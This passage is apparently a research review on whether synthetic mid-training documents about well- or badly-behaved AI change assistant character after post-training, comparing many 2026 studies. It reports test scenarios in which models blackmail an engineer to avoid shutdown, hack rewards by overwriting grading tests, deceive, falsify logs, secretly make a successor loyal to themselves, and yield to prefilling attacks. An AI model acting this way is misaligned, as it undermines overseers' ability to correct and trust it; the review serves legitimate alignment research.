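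But on Qwen3, the fine-tuning baseline with reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, where both versions chose almost no harmful actions. Each point on these curves comes from a single training seed. The group concedes that the benefit of the documents may not survive very large amounts of reasoning post-training, and says harder tests are needed to find out. This caveat applies most to commercial developers, who use a lot of post-training. However, two models that score near zero on an easy test may still differ on a harder one.

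The content of the documents mattered too, not just their subject. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added more detailed sub-rules. The Qwen2.5 models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases when trained with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. The group matched the amount of training data across the three specs, which is a looser control than giving every model identical fine-tuning examples.

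### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went back further and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted to know whether everything that people write about AI, including all the stories of machines turning on their makers, shapes how an assistant behaves. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then went through 50 billion tokens of mid-training. There were four main variants:

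- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary data, including whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- The filtered model trained on data from which the group had removed most text about AI. Its word list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and other text from the same corpus replaced them.
- The alignment model trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well. These made up about 1% of the total.
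- The misalignment model trained on the ordinary data plus the same amount of documents in which an AI behaves badly.

Each test question described a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The group wrote 2,671 such questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and produced about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

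Because the documents matched the questions so closely, a model might have learned little more than the answers. To check this, the group wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook and made no documents for them. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad action on 40% of these questions and the alignment model on 6%. The effect therefore also appeared in new scenarios, though these were still two-option questions on similar themes.

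All the models then received the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3's. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations (roughly 4 billion tokens over two passes) and preference training on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. The group left out reinforcement learning.

Tice and colleagues also made versions in which the synthetic documents came late. For one pair, they put about 500 million tokens of these documents into mid-training only. For another, they trained the finished unfiltered base on one billion more tokens, half synthetic documents and half replay. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the main set of questions when the prompt identified it as an AI.

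| Synthetic documents | Base model | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| none, and most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| good conduct, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| good conduct, mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| good conduct, last billion tokens only | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| bad conduct, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| bad conduct, mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
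| bad conduct, last billion tokens only | 73.5% | 47.5% |

The documents about good conduct had the clearest effect. When training included them throughout, post-training narrowed the gap to the unfiltered model only from about 36 points to 29. With other system prompts, the gap after post-training was between 22 and 26 points.

The model trained throughout on documents about bad conduct was worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, at 50.8% against 44.7%, but behaved considerably better afterwards. Testing only the base models would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the two assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it, but they have not shown this.

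### Half a billion tokens at the end

The late versions are the closest match to a hidden step, because they share a checkpoint with the model they are compared with. The models in the fifth and bottom rows were trained on the same 550 billion tokens through pretraining and mid-training. Each was then trained on one billion more tokens (roughly 240 updates), and only half of those tokens differed in kind between the two models. After identical post-training, one model chose the bad action in 14.4% of cases and the other in 47.5%.

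After post-training, the gap between the good-conduct and bad-conduct versions was 14 points when the documents ran throughout training, 27 when they appeared only in mid-training, and 33 when they came last. The gap was smallest for the models that saw the documents throughout, even though they saw about ten times as many as the models that saw them last. Much of this pattern comes from the odd result for bad conduct. Among the good-conduct versions, the one with documents throughout training had the lowest rate after post-training, though the rate for the one with late documents was only 2 points higher.

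For the last billion tokens, Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero back to 0.000225, three quarters of its pretraining peak, and then lowered it to zero again. Adding the same documents at a much lower learning rate might have a smaller effect.

Ordinary ability tests would have shown little sign of this extra training. After post-training, the model with late bad-conduct documents averaged 0.49 across seven benchmarks, the same as the unfiltered model, and the one with late good-conduct documents averaged 0.47. Someone who used these scores to check that the assistants shared a base would have found no reason to doubt it.

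The effect was also narrow. On a personality questionnaire, the groups of base models hardly differed in traits such as openness and agreeableness. The good-conduct documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. So the experiment supports a claim about how models choose in high-stakes situations involving AI, but gives little reason to think that such documents change warmth or humour, the traits on which Claude Mythos 5.1 fell behind its predecessor.

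In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the base model's answers much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. This may be because many of the stories' tokens go to plot and scenery, or because their situations were far from those in the test.

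Identical fine-tuning can preserve a difference between two base models or overwhelm it, depending on the training examples. Further fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left each model's rate of bad choices roughly unchanged. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all four main variants broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection.

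The post-training data also made the gap more likely to persist. Its safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap.

### Differences that come from chance

Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per variant. Their error margins come from rewording the questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. This is a serious gap because two bases trained on the same data can respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

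In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) measured this kind of variation in 278 very small models. The models learned about the positions of 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two of them. They differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the data. Their final pretraining losses all fell within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the same new task, working out angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities from only one region, either the Americas or the rest of the world, while the test mixed the two. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

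Most of the models did well on new questions of the kind they had practised, with a median accuracy of 89%, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. The good and poor models differed in how they represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%, but it stayed at about 7% when they trained the same models to imitate its outputs instead. So two base models can produce nearly the same text and still learn different things from the same examples.

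The task has little to do with character and these models are tiny, so the sevenfold range is not a good estimate for commercial assistants. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They fine-tuned different checkpoints from Olmo 3's general pretraining on examples of insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The same examples made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched back and forth as pretraining went on.

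The group also took two checkpoints, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, and gave both the same post-training on 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them about safety. It then tested both with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for resistance and the later one 21%. Wen, Wu and colleagues chose this pair because the first had done consistently well on simpler tests and the second consistently badly, so a typical pair would probably differ less. But the training data between the two checkpoints came from the same random shuffle, and an outsider would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

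Chance differences of this sort weaken some comparisons more than others. Tice and colleagues' models trained with the documents throughout came from separate pretraining runs, so part of the gap between them could be due to chance. Their late versions share a checkpoint, so chance differences in the first 500 billion tokens can't explain the gap between those. The aligned versions also beat the unfiltered model wherever the documents were inserted and on both sets of questions, and the documents are a much more likely cause of such a consistent result than chance. Both copies also started from the same checkpoint in the cheese experiment and the trading ships case.

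### From experiments to products

Assistants with the same post-training can have different characters. The trading-ship models and the late versions by Tice and colleagues are both clear examples.

These results don't show how often earlier training causes such differences between products, because the researchers wrote their documents to change the behaviour they then measured. A developer that adds code, mathematics or long books isn't trying to change that behaviour. Products also differ from the experiment in scale and post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test frontier models, reasoning post-training or realistic agent tasks.

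An early experiment at Anthropic came closer to commercial conditions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained one copy of a Claude Haiku base model on documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score while violating the intent of the request. They trained another copy on documents saying that Claude never does this. Neither set of documents contained demonstrations. After minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answers, the two copies were compared with a model trained without the documents. The first was more deceptive and flattered users' political views more, while the second flattered them less.

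Hu and colleagues then replaced the minimal training with methods closer to those used for products. The most harmful effects almost disappeared, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code. Some weaker effects remained, such as a difference in political flattery after certain kinds of reinforcement learning. They applied each post-training method on its own and expected a full sequence to shrink the effects further. It is therefore risky to assume that an effect will be as large in a commercial model as in a small open one, even though the direction was often the same.

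Alignment mid-training is no longer limited to small open models. Anthropic says it trains Claude partly on documents in line with its constitution, and McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. If a developer revised such documents between two releases, it would change the base model in the same respect that a comparison of character is supposed to measure.

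For most releases, outsiders don't know whether the extra training included documents about how an AI behaves. DeepSeek's 839 billion additional tokens for V3.1 may have contained none, or they may have contained half a billion tokens of them, the amount in each of Tice and colleagues' late versions. That would have been 0.06% of the total. V3.1 is about a hundred times larger than those models and had far more post-training, so the same amount might have had no lasting effect on it.

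## How much of a mid-training difference survives post-training

Post-training might erase what a base model learned from half a billion tokens of documents, or build on it. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that the effects of documents about Anthropic's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained a reasoning model on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI and found no lasting difference, on average, in how it acted as an agent. Baines and colleagues cut the rate at which a model followed the rules in its documents from 90% to 13% by changing 164 fine-tuning examples. Differences in what the later training rewarded and in how closely the tests resembled the documents explain much of the disagreement.

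### Levels and gaps

An effect can survive post-training in two senses. The model may go on behaving as it did before, or it may go on differing from a sibling that had the same post-training but no documents. "Same base" claims depend on the second sense. If $T$ is how often a model shows some behaviour, the quantity to track is the gap

$$G = T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{no documents}}$$

where both models have gone through identical later training.

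The two senses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on documents about self-preservation, then tested them as email agents that learn they may be replaced. Baines and colleagues repeated this, but replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that went against the documents. With no answers replaced, the Qwen2.5 model that had seen the documents chose a harmful action in 6% of cases, while the one that hadn't seen them did so in 44%. With 2% of the answers replaced, the rates were 31% and 65%.

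In absolute terms, the first model had lost much of its good behaviour, but the gap had only narrowed from 38 points to 34. At 20% swapped, the model with documents did as much harm as the original Qwen2.5 assistant (67%), but still less than its sibling. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve, which started near 50% for a combination of documents and fine-tuning that scored 5% elsewhere in their paper. Baines and colleagues retested the released checkpoint and got 3%, so the steeper curve is probably right.

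### When later training points the same way

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trace this mostly to the base model. The safety training for that family consisted largely of chats without tools, so it taught the models little about acting as agents, and they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, differences between base models should show most clearly in situations that post-training hardly covers.

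The group then tried to change how the base model predicted an AI would behave. They had Claude write documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, and added stories in which an AI behaves admirably. None of this text covered the blackmail scenario. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, measured after light fine-tuning on ordinary chats. The rate was still falling when the set reached 350 million tokens.

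To see whether such gains last, the researchers made four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only generic fine-tuning, mainly on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The second trained on the constitution documents before the same fine-tuning, so comparing it with the first shows the effect of the documents. The other two also trained on the documents but had better fine-tuning data, on harmlessness or on the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout the run, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well.

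The first version didn't catch up during harmlessness training, even though that training rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents described. But the experiment can't show what happens when later training rewards something else.

A gap between two models' scores can also close because both reach the limit of the test's scale. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Two models that both score zero on this test could therefore differ a good deal elsewhere.

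Well-chosen post-training can produce similar improvements with very little data. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma. On their agent scenarios, this worked as well as fine-tuning on about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on those scenarios. A developer that fine-tuned two sibling models on such chats might remove most of a difference caused by mid-training documents, at least on these tests.

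### When later training is about something else

OpenAI ran the test closest to commercial reasoning training. Its team made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini that had finished standard pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, one on the same number of documents in which it chooses the misaligned action, and one on neither. The documents came from Tice and colleagues, and the team mixed in no other text. Each version then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

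The three finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming. On tests of alignment, they differed less as the tests became less similar to the documents.

| Test | Aligned against misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| questions from which the documents were written | clear gap in the expected direction | the model without documents came in between |
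| questions from an AI safety textbook | same direction, smaller gap | the model without documents came in between |
| seven chat tests | similar on five, with one win each on the other two | both did as well or better on every test |
| agent tasks | no significant difference on average | no significant difference on average |

OpenAI says that the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. But the first two rows show that the gap on close questions was still there at the end of training, so the model had kept something from the documents that didn't carry over to more realistic tests. The gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found, but all three OpenAI models also scored much higher, which left less room for a difference.

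The agent tasks included impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, and scenarios about secretly breaking rules. Results varied by scenario. The model with aligned documents did best at refusing to collude with another agent and at not falsifying logs, and worst at checking a long document honestly. An average near zero may therefore hide real differences, though with three models and many tests, some of the apparent differences will be noise.

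In the chat results, both the aligned and the misaligned stories improved scores on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs, and the misaligned stories improved them more. This is odd, because the misaligned stories should have lowered scores if the message of the stories had mattered. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good conduct from reinforcement learning more quickly. The team also raises the possibility that the documents taught the models to recognize when someone is testing them.

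A little arithmetic separates the two influences. Let $T_+$ and $T_-$ be the rates of good conduct after aligned and misaligned documents, and $T_0$ the rate with neither. Then

$$\text{message}=\frac{T_+-T_-}{2},\qquad \text{topic}=\frac{T_++T_-}{2}-T_0$$

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the two models that saw documents throughout training chose the good action 87.6% and 73.2% of the time after post-training, against 59.0% for the model that saw neither set. The documents' message accounted for about 7 points and their topic for about 21. When the documents came in the last billion tokens, the message accounted for more than the topic, about 17 points against 10. Salience would therefore help explain why post-training improved their model with bad-conduct documents so much, but it can't be the whole explanation, because removing most text about AI also improved the finished assistant.

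The topic of added training data matters as much to a "same base" claim as the message the data conveys. If a developer added a large collection of writing about AI risk to one of two copies of a base model, without intending to make the model better or worse, the assistants built from the two copies might still behave differently.

Later training can also weaken what a model learned from documents without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line in two semicolons. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the language and then fine-tuned it on solutions that used only four of the rules. The model applied the other four in 75% of the cases that called for them before fine-tuning, 68% after 256 examples, and 50% after 1,024. A copy trained without the Python 4 documents almost never used those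 four rules, so most of the gap between the two models survived.

### When later training contradicts the documents

Baines and colleagues tested direct contradiction in their trading-ship experiment. When every fine-tuning example fitted both motives, the documents had determined whether GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter (Charter) or chose the lowest price (Coin) in new cases where the two conflicted. In those cases, the Charter crew cost about one and a half times as much as the Coin crew on average.

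The group then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases in which the clerk picked the cheap crew over the Charter crew. The share of new cases in which the model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse test, 164 examples favouring the Charter reduced the Coin model's choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

At 2% of the data, that sounds like an absurdly small dose. But only those 164 examples carried any information about which motive the developer wanted, and they all pointed the same way. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose a Charter clerk would pick the cheap crew by mistake in 10% of such cases and a Coin clerk would pick it in 90%. Then

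$$\frac{P(\text{Charter}\mid D)}{P(\text{Coin}\mid D)}=\left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{164}\times\frac{P(\text{Charter})}{P(\text{Coin})}$$

and the factor in brackets comes to a decimal point followed by 156 zeros before the first other digit. No realistic starting preference could outweigh it. Fine-tuning is much less thorough than this calculation, so some of the documents' effect could remain.

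The remaining effect is measured against control models trained on the same amount of unrelated text. The table shows the difference between the models and their controls in how often they made the choice the documents favoured, calculated from the group's full results.

| Model | Documents | Gap with ambiguous examples | Gap with 164 contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 53 points | 8 points |
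| GLM-4.5-Air | Coin | 37 points | 37 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 32 points | −5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Coin | 37 points | 6 points |

In three of the four rows, the contrary examples removed most or all of the gap. The second row is the exception. The Coin model's level fell by half, but the control's fell by just as many percentage points, from 55% to 9%, so the gap remained. The Coin model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter crew (46% to 38%), although Baines and colleagues write that the contrary examples reversed the preference in both directions. They do identify this model in an appendix as the one case of significant resistance. Each cell comes from one training run, so the exception could be due to chance.

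The remaining Charter motive also depended on price. With purely ambiguous examples, the model kept choosing the Charter crew as the group raised that crew's price. After the 164 contrary examples, it followed the Charter much less often as the price rose. The 13% is an average over the tested prices, so it would have been different with a cheaper or more expensive Charter crew.

Both sets of documents lost most of their effect when 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured the lowest price and the rest were ambiguous. Real post-training data has many authors and graders, so it is probably closer to this mix than to 8,192 examples that are all ambiguous.

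The effects of mid-training documents can survive fine-tuning on contrary data if the documents explain that data in advance. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens of text about AIs that misbehave only in a special research mode, identified by an invented word, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the model on more than 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that mode.

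Outside that mode, the finished model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same prompts and fine-tuning but no documents. On a wider set of alignment tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. Every fine-tuning example here showed bad conduct, whereas 2% had been enough to overturn the Charter. But the documents had given the model a way to interpret those examples that was compatible with behaving well elsewhere, so the examples did less to shift it away from good conduct.

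The protection was incomplete. When the system prompt described an ordinary "quarantine mode" without using the invented word, the rate of harmful advice rose to 51%. Part of the benefit also depended little on what the documents said about safety. Documents in which the special mode only made the AI mention baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, still reduced misbehaviour by 9 to 13 points on average.

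### Talk and conduct

The difference between the two Charter models, 90% against 13%, appeared only in the assignment task, so someone who just chatted with them would have missed it. Baines and colleagues quizzed both models on the charter's rules and asked how they would pick a crew. They also asked about other settings, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, and made the models choose between a fairness policy and a cheaper supplier. The two models knew the rules equally well and endorsed them about equally often.

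Work on Claude has found milder versions of the same split. After training on constitution documents, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Kutasov and colleagues saw this even in Claude Opus 4.5. They also found that reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values, which they can't explain. But before reinforcement learning, the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. Knowledge of the documents therefore predicted conduct fairly well in those models, which had received only light, generic fine-tuning, but poorly in the trading-ship models after the contrary examples.

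Two assistants can therefore describe their values the same way because they trained on the same documents, yet act differently because of a small part of their post-training. Two models should also be able to act differently because of their different bases, yet describe themselves in the same words if post-training taught them to.

### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

Developers hope that documents will cover situations that their training examples don't. Baines and colleagues tested this hope with the Charter, which has seven rules for choosing between crews. All seven appeared in the documents, but only five decided an assignment in the fine-tuning examples. This time every example followed the Charter, even where it cost more.

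On the five demonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air reached 98% with or without Charter documents, so clear examples had closed the gap. On the other two, the model with Charter documents followed the rule in 53% of cases and the control in 19%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The group reads this as weak generalization, and 53% is poor for a developer who needs a rule followed. But 34 points is a large difference between two models with identical post-training. It appeared only on the rules that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate, as Kutasov and colleagues' account of the blackmail would predict.

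Even this partial success relied on examples inside the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific case, and the others only described how clerks work. Gemma 3 12B followed the Charter in 37% of new cases when the group trained it on descriptions alone and then on the ambiguous assignments, compared with 65% for the usual mixture and 22% for the control. Some of what looks like learning from principles may be ordinary learning from demonstrations written as prose.

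In *Constitutional midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) studied documents about a constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, the documents helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure or a conflict after fine-tuning. The trading-ship results were similar, in that a motive learned from documents persisted unless a rule became expensive or an example contradicted the motive.

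### Copying answers or earning rewards

Baines and colleagues found that replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can change which motive a model ends up with, even when the task is equally ambiguous in both cases.

This comparison used Gemma 4 26B and added the effect of the Charter documents to Google's finished assistant, a method called grafting. With supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised Charter choices by 34 points over the control according to the paper's text, although its results table implies 20. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the rise was only 8 points, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. The reward didn't favour either motive, because the same crew was correct under both.

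This may have happened because the model already leaned that way. Before any training on the task, even the Charter version picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter crew (32% against 26%, with many answers that fitted neither or that the scoring program couldn't read). If training strengthens whatever a model tries first, a small lean could grow. The group doesn't offer this explanation, and testing it would take more runs.

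When the model could reason before answering, the documents gave a moderate advantage at the start, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. In its reasoning, the Charter model often narrowed down the crews with the charter's criteria, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in its documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. It had evidently retained some of the documents' content, but the group couldn't tell whether it had lost particular rules or retained them without applying them.

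Reinforcement learning does not always shrink the gap. O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models directly for dangerous advice while the system prompt placed them in the special mode. Models that had not been trained on the documents, and received this reward under ordinary prompts, became misaligned almost everywhere. Models trained on documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour stayed close to harmless outside the mode in every run. Each set of documents covering only one kind failed in at least one run. All of O'Brien's models answered without written reasoning, as did the Gemma models for which the Charter advantage nearly vanished, so the training method alone can't explain the different outcomes.

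### Bigger models and more documents

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models keep more of what the documents taught. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, predicts substantially larger effects in frontier models because open models had picked up less broad misbehaviour from narrow training than GPT-4o had. OpenAI's result suggests the opposite, since its model showed smaller gaps than the 6.9-billion-weight models of Tice and colleagues, but its post-training was also different.

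Model size has no simple effect within single studies either, where the recipe stays nearly the same. In the trading-ship experiment, documents never influenced the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. After training on 50 million tokens of Charter documents and ambiguous examples, the 12-billion-weight model followed the Charter in 65% of cases and the 27-billion-weight model in 62%. O'Brien and colleagues found that their method didn't work in a model with 30 billion weights, worked at 120 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. They had tuned the recipe on the middle model, which probably explains why it did best. A null result at one size may therefore be due more to the recipe than to the model.

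Adding documents helps up to a point. GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter in 90% of cases after 190 million tokens of documents and 89% after a billion. With the 164 contrary examples, the extra 810 million tokens raised the rate only from 13% to 17%. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results with 300 million tokens of documents. With 1.8 billion, harmful advice outside the special mode rose from 26% to 38%. They suspect that, in such large amounts, the descriptions of misbehaviour influenced the model more than the statement that the misbehaviour belonged only to one mode. Kutasov and colleagues saw steady improvement up to 350 million tokens, but didn't test more.

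### Where the studies still can't be reconciled

The table compares the main results by the conditions that seem to matter. All the gaps are between models with the same later training.

| Experiment | Later training | Test | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, small Claude model | reinforcement learning for harmlessness | agent scenarios unlike the documents | lead lasted throughout |
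| OpenAI, model like o4-mini | reasoning training, no safety data | questions close to the documents | present, but small |
| OpenAI, same model | the same | agent tasks | none on average |
| Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | ambiguous examples | same task, motives in conflict | 53 points (Charter) |
| Baines and colleagues, same model | 164 contrary examples | the same | 8 points (Charter) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 120 billion weights | harmful advice in a special mode | advice outside the mode | 28 points |

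Contrary data is the best-established of these conditions, because Baines and colleagues changed it while holding everything else fixed. Distance is the next best established. OpenAI tested one set of models at several distances and the gap shrank each time, but the tests also differed in format and difficulty. The evidence on model size is too mixed to support a prediction.

The first and third rows remain hard to reconcile. Both concern agents in situations far from the documents, with opposite results. Harmlessness training may have helped Claude apply what it had learned from the documents, whereas training on mathematics and coding gave OpenAI's model no occasion to do so. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described Claude itself and gave reasons for its conduct, while OpenAI's were about fictional AIs in set dilemmas. OpenAI says its negative result applies only to this type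 of document and that others might generalize better.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train copies of one base model on constitution documents, stories about dilemmas or neutral text, then give some copies of each kind reasoning training alone and others reasoning training with harmlessness tasks. If only the constitution documents produced a lasting gap in agent tests, their content would be the cause. If both the constitution documents and the stories produced a lasting gap, but only when followed by harmlessness tasks, the cause would be the later training. None of these studies ran all six combinations on one model. Baines and colleagues also caution that their fine-tuning was narrow, that their general instruction training used only a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training, and that the leading companies may have better methods than the public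 ones copied in the study.

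## Whether ordinary mid-training data changes character

Researchers wrote most of the documents in those experiments to describe how an AI behaves. Ordinary mid-training data is mostly mathematics, code, quiz questions and good web pages, which developers add to raise test scores. Controlled experiments show that such data can change how a finished model writes and reasons. Whether it changes a model's values is an open question, because no direct test has turned up.

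### Eleven bodies of text and a personality questionnaire

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested whether ordinary text affects something like personality in a language model. They continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3 8B base model on 11 different bodies of text, including court cases, classic books, medical papers and programming forums. They limited every source to 68.6 million tokens, the size of the smallest. They then gave each of the 11 variants a 1,000-item questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of five broad human personality traits. Scores run from 1 to 5.

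| Trait | Before the extra training | Lowest variant | Highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (court cases) | 3.27 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (classic books and Wikipedia) | 3.46 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two programming mixes) | 3.16 (classic books; medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (court cases) | 3.14 (mathematics) |
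| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (classic books) | 3.15 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |

The group concludes that training in a particular field gives a model a stable personality profile, but the scores only weakly support this. A model that picked its answers at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Before the extra training, Llama 3 8B averaged between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44, so its answers looked a lot like random ones. The variants trained further had averages about as close to 3.

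Some of the shifts are still larger than chance variation in the answers would explain. If each trait had about 200 questions, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of roughly 0.13 points. About two thirds of the 55 shifts are less than twice that, and the largest is 0.42. But most of the larger shifts are falls in extraversion and neuroticism, which dropped in nearly every variant. If a trait falls whether the model was trained on court cases or programming forums, the extra training itself may be the cause. The study had no control trained on more general web text, which would have helped to settle this.

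The group also traces the traits to features of the text. It expected text with many commands to raise extraversion. The mathematics mix had by far the most commands, but the variant trained on it scored 2.99 for extraversion, slightly below average. Across all 11 variants, the correlation between commands and extraversion, calculated from the published tables, is about −0.3, the opposite of what the group expected.

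Questionnaires are a poor way to study base models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when the researchers shuffled the answer options, base models chose almost evenly among them, whatever the question. Much of the variation in answers before shuffling came from biases such as favouring the option labelled A. *CAPE* (2025) reports that reordering the questions changed the Big Five profile of Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the model that Wang, Zhuang and Liu used. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave steadier answers.

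A stable questionnaire profile may still be a poor guide to behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the questionnaire answers of 11 models with their behaviour on tests of risk-taking, flattery, honesty and implicit bias. Of 88 correlations with Big Five traits, only three were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it much better when the test followed in the same conversation. For flattery, the correlation disappeared when the questions and the test were in separate conversations. The study compared answers within each model under different settings, so large differences between models might still predict behaviour.

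The Llama variants had no post-training either. Even a convincing difference between them would leave open whether it survives in an assistant.

### Models that call themselves Claude

A clearer effect appears when researchers ask a model what it is. In one experiment, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several commercial assistants and removed the examples that mentioned AI models or companies. They fine-tuned open models on the remaining examples, with answers written by people as a control. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, such as who made it, eight times each.

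Before any fine-tuning, the larger Olmo 3 base model claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. Even fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised the GPT figure to 45.5%. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers raised it to 70.5%. After fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on the human-written answers.

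The examples contained no names, so the model must have learned earlier which name goes with which writing style. To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English and repeated the training on three finished assistants. The effect almost vanished in two. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so content may also have contributed.

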